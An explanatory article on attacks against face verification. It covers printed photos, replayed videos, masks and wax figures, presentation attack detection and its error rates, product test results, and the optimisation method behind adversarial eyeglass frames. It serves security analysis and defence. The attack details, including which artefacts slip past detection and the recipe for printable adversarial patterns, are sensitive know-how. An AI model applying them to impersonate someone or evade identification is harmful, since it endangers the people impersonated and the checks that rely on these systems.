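# Presentation attacks and adversarial attacks on face recognition: what the attacker must do and what an operator can see

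## How face verification works and where it can be attacked

Face verification automatically compares a newly captured face with the reference stored for one claimed identity. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by face, and an airport gate does it when a traveller scans a passport. Identification is a related task that searches for a captured face among many stored ones, such as those on a watch list.

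Research on deceiving these systems deals mainly with two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, someone puts something such as a printed photograph, a video playing on a phone, or a mask in front of the camera to interfere with the result. An adversarial attack exploits a weakness of neural networks, the trained programs that compare the faces. A small, calculated change to an image can alter a network's output even though a person still sees the same face.

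What the attacker must do depends mostly on where the attack enters the system. A recurring claim in the literature, which holds for only some attacks, is that presentation attacks need the attacker's active participation and may be noticed by staff, while adversarial faces need no participation when the system checks the face.

### From the camera to a decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual sequence of steps. The camera captures a digital image, and a face detector finds the face and draws a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes and nose, and rotates, shifts and scales the image until they sit at standard positions. On a common benchmark, extra alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a face recognition network, from 98.87% with a simple crop to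 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors.

In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) aligned each face using five landmarks (two eyes, the nose and two corners of the mouth), shrank it to 160 by 160 pixels and rescaled its colour values to run from about −1 to 1. Anything an attacker shows to the camera has to keep its effect through all of these steps, and under whatever light, pose and distance the attempt involves. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), a paper on eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, points out that attackers at the camera may control only their own appearance, not how it is converted into pixels. An attacker who can insert a finished image after the camera does not have this limitation.

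Feature extraction comes next. A neural network converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Training adjusts the network until two pictures of one person give lists that point in nearly the same direction, while pictures of two different people give lists that point in different directions. The usual measure of agreement between a stored list *a* and a fresh list *b* is cosine similarity:

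similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so the score is always between −1 and 1. The system compares the score with a fixed match threshold to accept or reject the face.

Deb and colleagues tested their images on ArcFace, a publicly available recognition network, and counted a score above 0.28 as a match. Real networks produce hundreds of numbers per face, but a made-up example with three shows the arithmetic. Suppose the stored reference is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the fresh capture is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the system accepts the match. A stranger whose capture gives (0.28, 0, 0.96) scores 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 and is rejected. An attacker tries to push the score above the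 threshold to match someone else's reference, or below it to avoid being recognised.

Deb and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.28 to give a false accept rate of 0.1%, meaning that one in a thousand comparisons between two different people passes as a match. They found this threshold by comparing all possible pairs of images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs from the web. The collection yields about 87 million pairs, nearly all of different people, so even this rate produces about 87,000 false matches.

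Thresholds also vary from paper to paper. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023), a later paper with the same first author, gives 0.36 as the ArcFace threshold at the same false accept rate. One of its altered photographs scores 0.33 against the original, which is too low to match at that threshold but would be a match at the 2019 one. The two papers may have used differently trained copies of ArcFace or different test pairs, so their scores may not be comparable. Still, the example shows why a success rate means little without its threshold. Raising the threshold makes it harder to pass as someone else but easier to avoid being matched to one's own photograph.

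A false accept rate is also measured without anyone trying to fool the system. Adler (2007), in *Biometrics system security*, describes it as the measure of how well a system withstands "zero-effort" attackers. Sharif and colleagues likewise remark that developers have traditionally assumed, when evaluating face recognition, that no one is trying to fool it. A system with an excellent false accept rate may therefore do badly against a printed photograph.

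### What attackers want and what they know

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to be accepted as a particular other person, while in an evasion attack they try to keep the system from matching them to their own stored picture. Papers also call evasion dodging or obfuscation, and they define its success differently. Sharif and colleagues attacked systems that sorted each face into a fixed list of known people, so they counted dodging as successful when the system named somebody else. Deb and colleagues counted an evasion as successful when the altered image scored below the threshold against the person's own stored picture, whether or not it resembled anyone else's.

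Impersonation is the obvious danger in verification, where a match opens the phone or the gate. Evasion normally just gets a person refused, but some people want to be refused. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the testing part of an international standard, gives the example of someone who is being forced to unlock a device and may want the unlock to fail. It also gives an example from identification, in which a person on a block list may want the search to return no name, so that no human operator takes a closer look.

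Setting the threshold is also harder for identification than for verification, because each search makes many comparisons. At a false accept rate of 0.1% per comparison, a search through 10,000 stored faces would produce about ten false candidates on average. Operators of large galleries need a stricter threshold or people to review the candidates, and usually both.

A white-box attacker knows the network's design and trained parameters, and can use them to calculate which small changes to an image will move the score fastest. Deb and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic against a deployed system because the attacker may not have access to the model.

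A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but can send trial images to the system and learn from the results, or build the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. Deb and colleagues report that one query-based method needs at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic adversarial face, and that most commercial products allow only a few at a time. AdvFaces is what its developers call a semi-whitebox attack. They trained an image generator with full access to FaceNet, then used its images on other systems without further access to any model.

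An attacker's knowledge of the model affects how much preparation an attack takes and how well it works, but two attackers with very different knowledge could look exactly alike in front of the camera at the gate.

### Eight points of attack

The standard map of where an attack can enter is older than modern face recognition. Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle of IBM published it in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001). They used fingerprints for illustration and extended the analysis to other biometrics. Applied to faces, the eight points are these:

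| Point | Place in the system | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera | Presents a fake or altered face |
| 2 | The channel from the camera to the feature extractor | Submits a stored or altered image in place of the live capture |
| 3 | The feature extractor | Makes the program output features of the attacker's choice |
| 4 | The channel from the extractor to the matcher | Swaps the extracted features for others |
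| 5 | The matcher | Makes the program report a false score |
| 6 | The stored references, or gallery | Adds, alters or replaces a reference |
| 7 | The channel from the gallery to the matcher | Changes a reference on its way to the comparison |
| 8 | The final decision | Overrides the accept or reject |

Most attacks on face recognition in the research literature enter at the camera (point 1), in the channel behind it (point 2) or in the gallery (point 6). Attacking the remaining points requires ordinary computer intrusion. For example, an attacker who can overwrite the final decision does not need a deceptive face.

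An attacker can tamper with the gallery without breaking into the system. References enter the gallery through enrolment, which often starts with a photograph that the applicant supplies. An attacker can therefore reach point 6 by submitting a deceptive photograph, which the system's owner then stores.

The international standard on presentation attacks covers only point 1. The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (second edition, August 2023) defines a presentation attack as anything a person presents to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". Its notes list artefacts, mutilations and replays as possible methods, and impersonation and non-recognition as possible goals. Part 3 repeats the definition almost word for word.

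This definition covers any object presented to the camera to mislead the system, however the attacker designed it. Sharif's eyeglass frames were designed by mathematical optimisation against a neural network, which makes them an adversarial attack. They are also a presentation attack, because the attacker wears them in front of a working camera to mislead the system.

Surveys of the field show that presentation attacks and adversarial attacks overlap. *Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Kong, Wang and Li, 2022) treats "physical face attack" and "face presentation attack" as synonyms, and lists glasses alongside make-up, tattoos and wigs. Kilany and Mahfouz class eyeglasses as spoofing artefacts, with masks and replayed videos, but their table of adversarial methods also has an entry marked "physical". Any rule that assigns one property to presentation attacks and the opposite property to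 adversarial attacks will therefore fail for attacks that belong to both families.

ISO/IEC defines an "artefact" as an artificial object or representation that carries a copy of a biometric trait or a synthetic pattern. Its wider term, "presentation attack instrument", covers any object or bodily characteristic that an attacker uses. In common usage, an artefact is the object the attacker holds up or wears, such as a print, a screen, a mask or a pair of glasses.

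The standard defines presentation attack detection (PAD) as automated, so a guard who spots a mask is not performing PAD. According to a note in the standard, PAD cannot infer a person's intent. The system works only from the capture, so it may be unable to tell an attack from a clumsy but honest attempt.

ISO/IEC's series on presentation attacks does not cover tampering with the sensor or with the communication between the capture equipment and the rest of the system. It also excludes morphs, which are blends of two faces that an applicant submits at enrolment so that both people match the stored picture. A separate ISO/IEC proposal, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers what it calls "type 2" attacks, in which the attacker feeds in data after the sensor. It leaves presentation attack testing to the existing series.

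### The claim about participation

*AdvFaces*, by Deb and colleagues, contrasts presentation attacks with adversarial faces. In a presentation attack, the hacker "needs to actively participate", either by wearing a mask or by showing the camera a photograph or video of the person being impersonated. This "may be conspicuous in scenarios where human operators are involved", such as airports. Adversarial faces "do not require active participation during verification". A nearby figure caption omits the "may" and states that, to a human observer, presentation attacks are more conspicuous than adversarial faces.

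The adversarial faces in *AdvFaces* are all digital images. The same caption describes them as digital attacks on either the probe (the fresh capture) or the gallery, and the paper's copy of Ratha's diagram shows them entering at points 2 and 6. In these experiments the software compared image files, and nobody held an altered picture up to a camera. Deb and colleagues thus contrast objects at the camera with files in the system behind it. This contrast does not cover Sharif's glasses, which are also adversarial but work only while somebody is wearing them.

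The attacker has the least to do at verification when the attack is on the gallery, the set of enrolled images. In Deb and colleagues' border-control example, an attacker who has already enrolled an altered picture only has to show up with an ordinary face on the day of travel.

The channel behind the camera is a harder case. Someone must either replace the live capture with the altered image while the check is running or have already planted a program to do it. Replacing the image during the check is certainly an act at the moment of verification, even though staff cannot see it. Deb and colleagues do not discuss how the image gets into the channel, which makes their sentence about participation hard to assess.

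Little evidence supports the part about conspicuousness. *AdvFaces* reports no experiment in which people looked at the images, and none that compared them with masks or replays. It measures likeness with structural similarity, a formula that compares brightness and contrast patterns in two pictures. A high value suggests that an altered photograph would pass a casual glance, but it cannot show what a border officer would notice about a traveller.

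Later papers repeat the claim. Deb, Mistry and Parthe again say that masks and replays may be conspicuous where human operators are involved. They also call physical adversarial attacks, including glasses, hat stickers, projected light and eye make-up, unrealistic in an operational setting with an operator present. Kilany and Mahfouz closely follow the 2019 wording, saying that with adversarial faces the attacker "need not actively engage" in authentication, whereas operators may notice the participation that a presentation attack requires. *Scientific Reports* published their survey on 22 August 2025, and a preprint server later carried the same work, so the preprint should not count as a newer, independent confirmation. None of these passages cites a test of what operators notice.

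### Presence, activity and visibility

We can describe an attack by whether the attacker must be present, whether they must do or wear anything unusual, and who could see it. This is more useful than asking whether the attack needs "active participation," which can mean two different things. The claim also ties both meanings to visibility.

Being in front of the camera is different from actively participating in the attack. A traveller who relies on a doctored enrolment photograph must stand at the gate but does nothing unusual there. If an attacker instead feeds in an image behind the camera, there may be nobody in front of the lens while the attacker works at a keyboard. An attacker can be said to participate actively if the attack needs a special act or artefact at the moment of verification, beyond showing an ordinary face. By that definition, people who wear masks or adversarial glasses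 participate actively, and so does a person who swaps the image during the check. The traveller with the doctored photograph does not, because effort before the check does not count.

Sharif and colleagues offer the better test of visibility. They call an attack inconspicuous if neither a person at the scene nor a person looking at what the sensor has gathered, for instance on a camera feed, would notice it. An attack's conspicuousness is how likely either of them is to notice it.

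A guard beside the gate can see a traveller from several angles, hear them speak and watch their hands. A colleague at a monitor has one flat, perhaps small, picture and may miss the edge of a mask that is obvious from two metres away. However, the monitor can show infrared light, which many cameras register and the eye does not. If an attacker replaces the image behind the camera, the guard sees nothing suspicious. The colleague sees the real scene if the monitor is fed from before the point of attack, and the substitute if it is fed from after. Many systems have neither observer, so ISO/IEC includes the degree of supervision in its description of an attack type, along with the object used and the attacker's goal.

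An operator may also see an object without recognising it as part of an attack. Sharif and colleagues require only that people who see their frames take them for something natural. They contrast the frames with the kind of heavy make-up that can defeat a bank's surveillance software but makes bystanders stare. They also say the attacker gains plausible deniability. A person whom the system fails to recognise can blame error or chance, and an officer who has noticed only a pair of glasses has little reason to disagree. On this view only some physical attacks are conspicuous, whereas Deb, Mistry and Parthe dismiss all of them wherever an operator is present.

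## Photographs, replayed videos and masks

Presentation attacks that use photographs, replayed videos or masks generally require the attacker to take part at the camera. How noticeable this is depends on the object and on whether anyone is watching.

### Why a copy of the face is enough

An attacker who uses a photograph, replayed video or mask needs to know very little about the system. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2023) explain in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* that a face recognition system is meant to tell people apart, not to judge whether the face before the camera is genuine. The network is trained to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same person, and a photograph of that person's photograph is another such picture. The attacker does not need the network's parameters or any trial queries because the target's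 own face supplies the right features.

Many current recognition models without PAD accept faces recaptured from a good screen, and researchers sometimes rely on this weakness for convenience. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) uses ordinary face images to test a different attack. The researchers displayed faces from a public benchmark on a good screen and recaptured them with the camera under test, so they did not have to recruit volunteers.

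### What the attacker brings and what others see

An attacker can make a print from one good picture of the target, taken from social media or with a hidden camera. A phone or tablet can display the same still picture. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) describes how some attackers bend the paper to give it a little depth, and others cut out the eyes or mouth so that their own blinking and speech show through. Either way, a person stands at the camera with a sheet of paper in front of their face, which anyone nearby would find odd. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues remark that most systems without PAD are vulnerable to simple attacks that a regular person would easily detect. On a video feed, the most obvious signs are the paper's edges and the attacker's fingers, but a reviewer sees neither if the photograph fills the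 frame.

To carry out a replay attack, the attacker needs a video of the target and a screen to play it on. The recorded face blinks and changes expression, so it looks more alive than a print. The attacker holds the device up to the camera or props it on a stand. At a staffed gate, this is about as conspicuous as using a print. In a remote identity check, the attacker may be alone at home, and the only signs a reviewer might see are the edge of the device or a reflection on its glass. If the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the same video directly into the system, those signs are absent and the attack is an injection.

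Rigid masks take more preparation. According to Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, software can build a three-dimensional model from two or more photographs, and some companies will make a mask for a reasonable price. A direct 3D scan gives a better likeness but is hard to obtain without the target's cooperation. The materials include paper, resin, plaster and plastic. The attacker wears the mask in front of the camera, with both hands free. The mask's surface does not move with the wearer's speech or expressions, and its edge and eyeholes may also show, more clearly to someone standing nearby than on a video feed.

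Silicone masks can cover the whole head and are flexible enough to move with the wearer's face. Ming and colleagues describe high-quality masks as expensive and complex to make, which keeps them much rarer than photographs and replays. Of all masks, staff are least likely to notice these, though only experiments with observers can show how often people miss them.

These requirements apply to impersonation. Evasion needs no likeness of anybody, so an off-the-shelf mask may do.

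### Telling a face from a copy

Presentation attack detection (PAD) systems check for signs that a face is live or that it is a copy. Passive PAD analyzes an image or video without asking the user to do anything, while active PAD asks for an action such as a blink or a head turn. Some systems also use special sensors. The table shows what each method aims to detect, based on Ming and colleagues with near-infrared added. It does not give measured success rates.

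| Cue | What the system examines | Artefacts it should catch | Artefacts it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Fine surface detail and quality lost in copying | Prints, replays, crude masks | High-quality masks |
| Depth | The relief of the face | Flat prints and screens | Masks |
| Near-infrared reflection | How the surface reflects light just beyond visible red | Screens, some mask materials | Prints that reflect infrared |
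| Pulse | Tiny colour changes caused by blood flow | Prints, masks, poor replays | High-quality replays |
| Unprompted movement | Blinking and changes of expression | Still photographs | Cut photographs, replays, masks |
| Challenge-response | A movement or phrase requested on the spot | Still photographs, recorded videos | Cut photographs, sophisticated deepfakes, masks |

Texture analysis can work from a single picture, but it needs high resolution and decent light. It can also depend heavily on the masks its developers used. *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work and reports that a network combining image quality with motion made no errors on 3DMAD, a dataset with 17 masks. It also reports that a common family of texture measures did not generalise well to masks of differing appearance in another dataset.

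Depth is a strong cue for detecting flat objects, particularly when a 3D sensor measures it directly. An ordinary camera has to estimate depth from the picture. According to Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues, a photograph fixed to a deformable surface can fool some simple 3D systems, and depth does little to expose a full mask because the mask is shaped like a face.

Under near-infrared light, an electronic display looks almost uniformly dark, so a replayed video shows hardly any face. Paper does not darken in this way. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) lists a dataset, Msspoof, whose attacks are black-and-white prints captured in visible and near-infrared light. Infrared can also distinguish skin from mask materials. Jia and colleagues report that one early method, which compared light reflected at 685 and 850 nanometres, classified 97.78% of samples correctly.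 Its developers used their own data, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the method works on masks made of other materials.

Pulse detection works against even a realistic mask because the mask hides the skin beneath it. A sufficiently faithful replay of a live face can defeat pulse detection because it also contains the colour changes that the pulse causes in the skin. The system needs a stretch of video to find a pulse, which Yu and colleagues consider inconvenient in practice.

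Systems that look for movement can compare how the face and its background move. A real head moves independently of the wall behind it. When an attacker holds up a picture that includes some background, the face and background move together, and when the picture is on a stand, neither may move. Challenge-response systems ask the user to do something that an old recording is unlikely to contain. However, a person in a mask can still turn their head on request, and the check takes honest users extra time.

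Many current PAD systems combine cues or use a neural network that learns its own. Yu and colleagues warn that a network trained only on the labels "live" and "spoof" may learn to rely on something arbitrary, such as the border of a screen, and then fail when the border is out of view. Attackers can also alter a print to mislead the PAD network, which makes the print a physical adversarial attack.

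### Counting the errors

The ISO/IEC testing standard provides measures for comparing these systems. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that PAD classifies as attacks. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures the whole system and is the share of impersonation attacks that both PAD and the matcher let through. Jia and colleagues call this rate by an earlier name, the impostor attack presentation match rate.

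Suppose testers present masks to a camera 100 times. PAD stops 92 of the presentations and passes 8. The matcher accepts 6 of those 8 as the target and rejects the other 2, perhaps because the likeness is poor. The APCER is 8/100 = 8%, and the IAPAR is 6/100 = 6%. If the same PAD stops 3 of 150 honest users, its BPCER is 3/150 = 2%.

This example assumes that PAD runs first and the matcher receives only what PAD passes. Yu and colleagues also describe a parallel arrangement that merges the PAD and matching scores into one, in which case testers have to measure the accept rate of the whole system directly. The two masks that passed PAD but failed to match are failed impersonations, but they might be successes for someone trying to evade a watch list.

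An average over different artefacts can hide a serious weakness. If the testers in the example also present 900 prints and PAD stops them all, the pooled error rate is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%, although PAD still misses 8% of masks. A useful test therefore reports a separate error rate for each kind of artefact.

A stricter PAD setting stops more attacks but also refuses more honest users. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report this trade-off in two ways. For uses such as border gates, where attacks are rare and delays are a major concern, they fix BPCER at 1% and report the attacks missed. For uses such as bank accounts, they fix APCER at 1% and report the honest users refused. They describe APCER as the rate at which fraud succeeds, but for impersonation this is true only if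 the matcher accepts every attack that PAD misses.

### Wax figures

Jia and colleagues used wax figures to test how matchers and PAD methods handle an extremely realistic artefact. They collected 2,300 pairs of images from the web, covering 745 celebrities. Each pair shows a celebrity's real face and the face of their wax figure. For 1,000 pairs, the two faces come from separate photographs. The other 1,300 come from photographs of the celebrity beside the figure, usually at its unveiling, so both faces were captured in the same light and by the same camera.

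In tests of three recognition systems at the recommended thresholds, OpenFace matched 95.26% of the wax faces in the whole collection to the real person, Face++ 94.30%, and VeriLook, a commercial product, 81.75%. The lowest rate in either part of the collection was 76.14%, for VeriLook on the separately taken photographs. VeriLook also matched fewer pairs of photographs of real people than the other two, so its lower rate only partly reflects resistance to wax faces.

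PAD did much worse on wax figures than on the artefacts its developers had designed it for. Jia and colleagues tested eight existing methods, whose averages of APCER and BPCER ranged from 27.83% to 54.33%. Random guessing would give about 50%. A reflectance-based method using ordinary colour pictures averaged 46.11%. Their own system, trained on wax figures, had an APCER of 7.82% and a BPCER of 15.64%, so it would have refused about one honest user in six, which few services could accept. The 20 volunteers who judged the faces also mistook many wax figures for real people.

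The study shows that a matcher can accept a very good likeness, but it compared photographs from the web and did not test wax figures in front of a working camera. The pairs from unveilings also share lighting, and often pose and expression, which makes matching easier. OpenFace matched 96.85% of those pairs and 93.20% of the others. An attacker could rarely make an artefact resemble the stored reference so closely.

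### Independent tests of products

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. In the impersonation task, with BPCER fixed at 1%, four algorithms missed none of the prints and replays when the frame and the attacker's hands were in view. When the view was zoomed in to exclude them, error rates rose for every algorithm, and the best missed 0.5%. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' warning about screen borders and suggests that some PAD systems depend on the same clues as a human reviewer.

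The best algorithm missed none of the 207 images of flexible silicone masks. Even if those images were independent trials, a true miss rate of about 1.4% could still produce that result. Images of the same mask or wearer are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. Ngan and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the artefacts that most developers handled badly. For one of these, the best algorithm missed 13% in the impersonation task and 62% in the evasion task. All the artefacts were public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category.

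More recent figures come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) held in 2025. It tested 6 active and 12 passive systems with 645 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers cheap attacks such as prints and screen replays, class B includes masks and cut-out photographs, and class C needs specialised hardware or more money. Facephi, another vendor, puts video playback in class B, so the boundary between classes A and B is not entirely clear.

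According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, a trade news report, three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for the rate of missed attacks (APCER), but only one of the twelve passive systems did. That system, made by Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and refused about 0.5% of honest users. Paravision puts the next-best passive system's miss rate at eight times its own, or about 14%.

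Paravision also claims to have beaten the best active system on security. It compares itself with the only active system that met every threshold, which missed 3.3% of attacks. Another active system missed no attacks but refused about 6% of honest users, above the 5% limit. A bank worried about fraud might well prefer that system.

Attacks that cost more are not always harder to detect. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the vendor Aware reports that its passive system blocked every class C attack. Only one passive system met the APCER standard, and it was not Aware's, so Aware's must have missed too many of the cheaper attacks. An earlier DHS test in 2024 found a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system had an error rate of 88% on screens and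 printouts, while the median was 2%.

None of these tests directly shows how well PAD detects artefacts it was not trained on, because an outside tester usually cannot know which artefacts the vendor used in training. Academic researchers can measure this by training a model on some kinds of artefact and testing it on others. Yu and colleagues conclude from such work that models easily overfit to familiar attacks and remain vulnerable to unknown ones. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), which adds nylon masks to the known artefacts, still calls generalisation to unseen attacks a persistent challenge. A 0% APCER on known masks is therefore weak evidence that PAD will detect a mask made from a new material.

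### From the laboratory to the field

A laboratory certificate records how one version of a product performed against one set of artefacts. FaceTec (2025), a vendor, lists a November 2025 test by a named laboratory in which version 9.7.92 of its software, running on Android, had an APCER of 0% on "Level 3" masks. Such a result is useful to a buyer, but it does not cover later versions, other kinds of phone or artefacts the laboratory did not try.

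*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology test runs software on stored images, as NIST did. A scenario test brings in people to use the system under conditions that imitate real use. An operational test examines the system where it is deployed. Tests on stored images are cheap and repeatable, but they don't measure how users behave or how the camera performs during use.

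Their own scenario test shows how much these conditions matter. In September 2024, 634 volunteers took pictures of themselves with three models of phone, and the researchers ran nine commercial passive PAD systems on the pictures. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of honest users. In office light with staff guiding the capture, seven of the nine systems kept BPCER below 3% on every phone. Four did so when volunteers used an automatic capture app on their own, and only one did in low light.

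One product refused no honest users in office light on any of the phones, but in low light it refused 66% of them on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers' statistical model of all nine products predicts that a system that refuses 1.4% of honest users in office light (a BPCER of 1.4%) would refuse 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

Howard and colleagues did not test attacks, so their results cannot show whether low light also helps a mask get through. But a company that sees a third of its evening customers refused has a strong reason to make PAD more lenient after deployment. If it did, its certified APCER would no longer apply.

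Repeated attempts also increase the risk. If a system misses 1.7% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 16% chance of passing PAD at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, since an artefact that works once will probably work again.

In normal use, most of the PAD alarms that staff review will come from honest users, because attacks are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, and PAD performs as well as the best passive system in RIVR. In 1,000 attempts, it would almost certainly flag the one attack, and it would also flag about five honest users.

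## Adversarial glasses, stickers and make-up

Instead of copying someone's face, an attacker at the camera can compute a pattern that misleads the recognition network and wear it on glasses, a hat, a sticker or their skin, or hold it up on a phone. How conspicuous the attack is depends largely on how much of the face the pattern covers and whether it looks like something people ordinarily wear.

### Turning a digital attack into a pair of glasses

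The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016 are the best-known example, and later attacks reuse parts of their method. Starting with digital images, they took a photograph *x* of the attacker and looked for a change *r* to its pixel values that would make a network identify the altered photograph, *x + r*, as a target person *t*.

If the network gives each person *c* on its fixed list of people a score *s*, the softmax loss measures how far it is from choosing the target:

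loss(x + r, t) = −log( exp(s_t) / Σ_c exp(s_c) )

The fraction is the target's share of the total, between 0 and 1. A share of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a share of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To impersonate the target, an attacker therefore looks for the *r* with the smallest loss. For evasion, the attacker puts their own identity in the formula and looks for the largest loss.

A white-box attacker can search for *r* by gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeats this a few hundred times.

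When Sharif and colleagues let the computer alter the whole face, every digital evasion and impersonation succeeded. The changes averaged only 1.7 per pixel, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and people would probably not see them. But printing such changes and scanning them back in introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as large as the change that made the attack work.

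An attacker working on a real face also cannot recolour the skin pixel by pixel. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the attacker cannot alter the background that the camera captures either. An attack's success rate on digital images is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in front of a camera.

Sharif and colleagues solved this by making large changes to a small area. They confined *r* to thick eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5% of the aligned image. In digital tests, evasion still succeeded every time. The success rate for impersonation fell only on a network trained to recognise 2,622 people, to about 92%. They then added three requirements so that the frames would also work when printed.

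The same frames have to work in many photographs because the wearer's pose and expression vary. The researchers collected a set *X* of photographs of the wearer and summed the loss over all of them. During the search, they also shifted and rotated the frames slightly to allow for movement of the glasses on the face.

The pattern should also be smooth. Cameras do not capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately, and a smooth pattern looks more natural. The measure of roughness is called total variation:

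TV(r) = Σ √[ (r_i,j − r_i+1,j)² + (r_i,j − r_i,j+1)² ]

The formula compares each pixel with the one below it and the one beside it, and adds nothing to the total if all three match. A pixel with a value of 0.5 whose two neighbours have values of 0.9 and 0.2 adds √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

Finally, the printer must be able to reproduce the colours. The researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to a set *P* of 30 printable colours. They gave each pixel colour *q* a non-printability score:

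NPS(q) = Π |q − p|, for all colours p in P

The score multiplies the distances between *q* and each printable colour, so it is zero if *q* matches any of them. Adding up the scores of all the pixels gives the score for the frames. The full search is then:

minimise over r: Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first sum runs over the photographs in *X*, and the constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of smoothness and printability. Giving smoothness more weight makes the frames look more natural but leaves fewer patterns that fool the network. No term measures whether a person would notice the frames, and smoothness is only a rough substitute for such a measure.

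### Three wearers in a controlled room

In the 2016 study, three of the researchers wore the printed frames themselves. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 images. The researchers had full access to the two networks they attacked, one trained to recognize 10 people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers.

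Evasion succeeded in at least 80% of the images in all six tests, and in every image in four of them. Impersonation was much less consistent:

| People known to the network | Wearer | Randomly chosen target | Success rate | Success rate with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
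| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In the fourth column, an attempt succeeded if the target was the network's most probable answer. In the last column, the network also had to give the target a probability above 0.85 (for the smaller network) or 0.90 (for the larger one). Two of the six pairings never succeeded under this stricter rule. At the 0.85 threshold, the smaller network still accepted about 92% of genuine images and no zero-effort impostors. But the thresholds stopped none of the attempts in the two pairings that had succeeded in every image.

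These percentages come from only three people, and the images from each session are nearly repeats of one another. Sharif and colleagues also did not test verification. In their test, to be taken for someone on a list of ten, a wearer had to look more like that person than like the other nine. At a passport gate, the wearer's embedding has to come close enough to one stored reference, however little they resemble anyone else.

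Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) credits the glasses with fooling ArcFace, but the 2016 experiments used an older network and two others built from it.

Sharif and colleagues also ran a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see. They tried many glasses patterns and used the service's answers to improve them. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. That is far fewer than the 1,000 that Deb and colleagues gave as the minimum for a different method. However, Sharif and colleagues had trained this copy of Face++ on only ten people, and it returned its three best candidates with confidence scores, which made the search easier. They tested the patterns only on digital images, and nobody wore physical glasses.

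Researchers still rarely test physical attacks on complete commercial systems. In their survey of work from 2016 to 2024, Wang and colleagues cite 26 papers that evaluated these attacks in the laboratory, where researchers photograph the wearer and pass the pictures to a network. They cite four that tried them on end-to-end systems such as phones.

### Stronger attacks tend to be easier to see

Wearer C's standard frames did not fool the smaller network in any image. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. With larger frames that covered 10% of the image, he evaded recognition in 80% of images, though the researchers acknowledged that these frames were more conspicuous. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Clive Owen, and even then he succeeded in only about one image in six.

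The same researchers found a similar trade-off in digital tests of hiding faces from a widely used face detector. When they altered only the face, they had to change each pixel by about 16 on average, which was sometimes visible. Adding accessories such as a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat reduced the required change to about 3. The pixels then looked almost normal, but a person wearing all of those accessories might look unusual.

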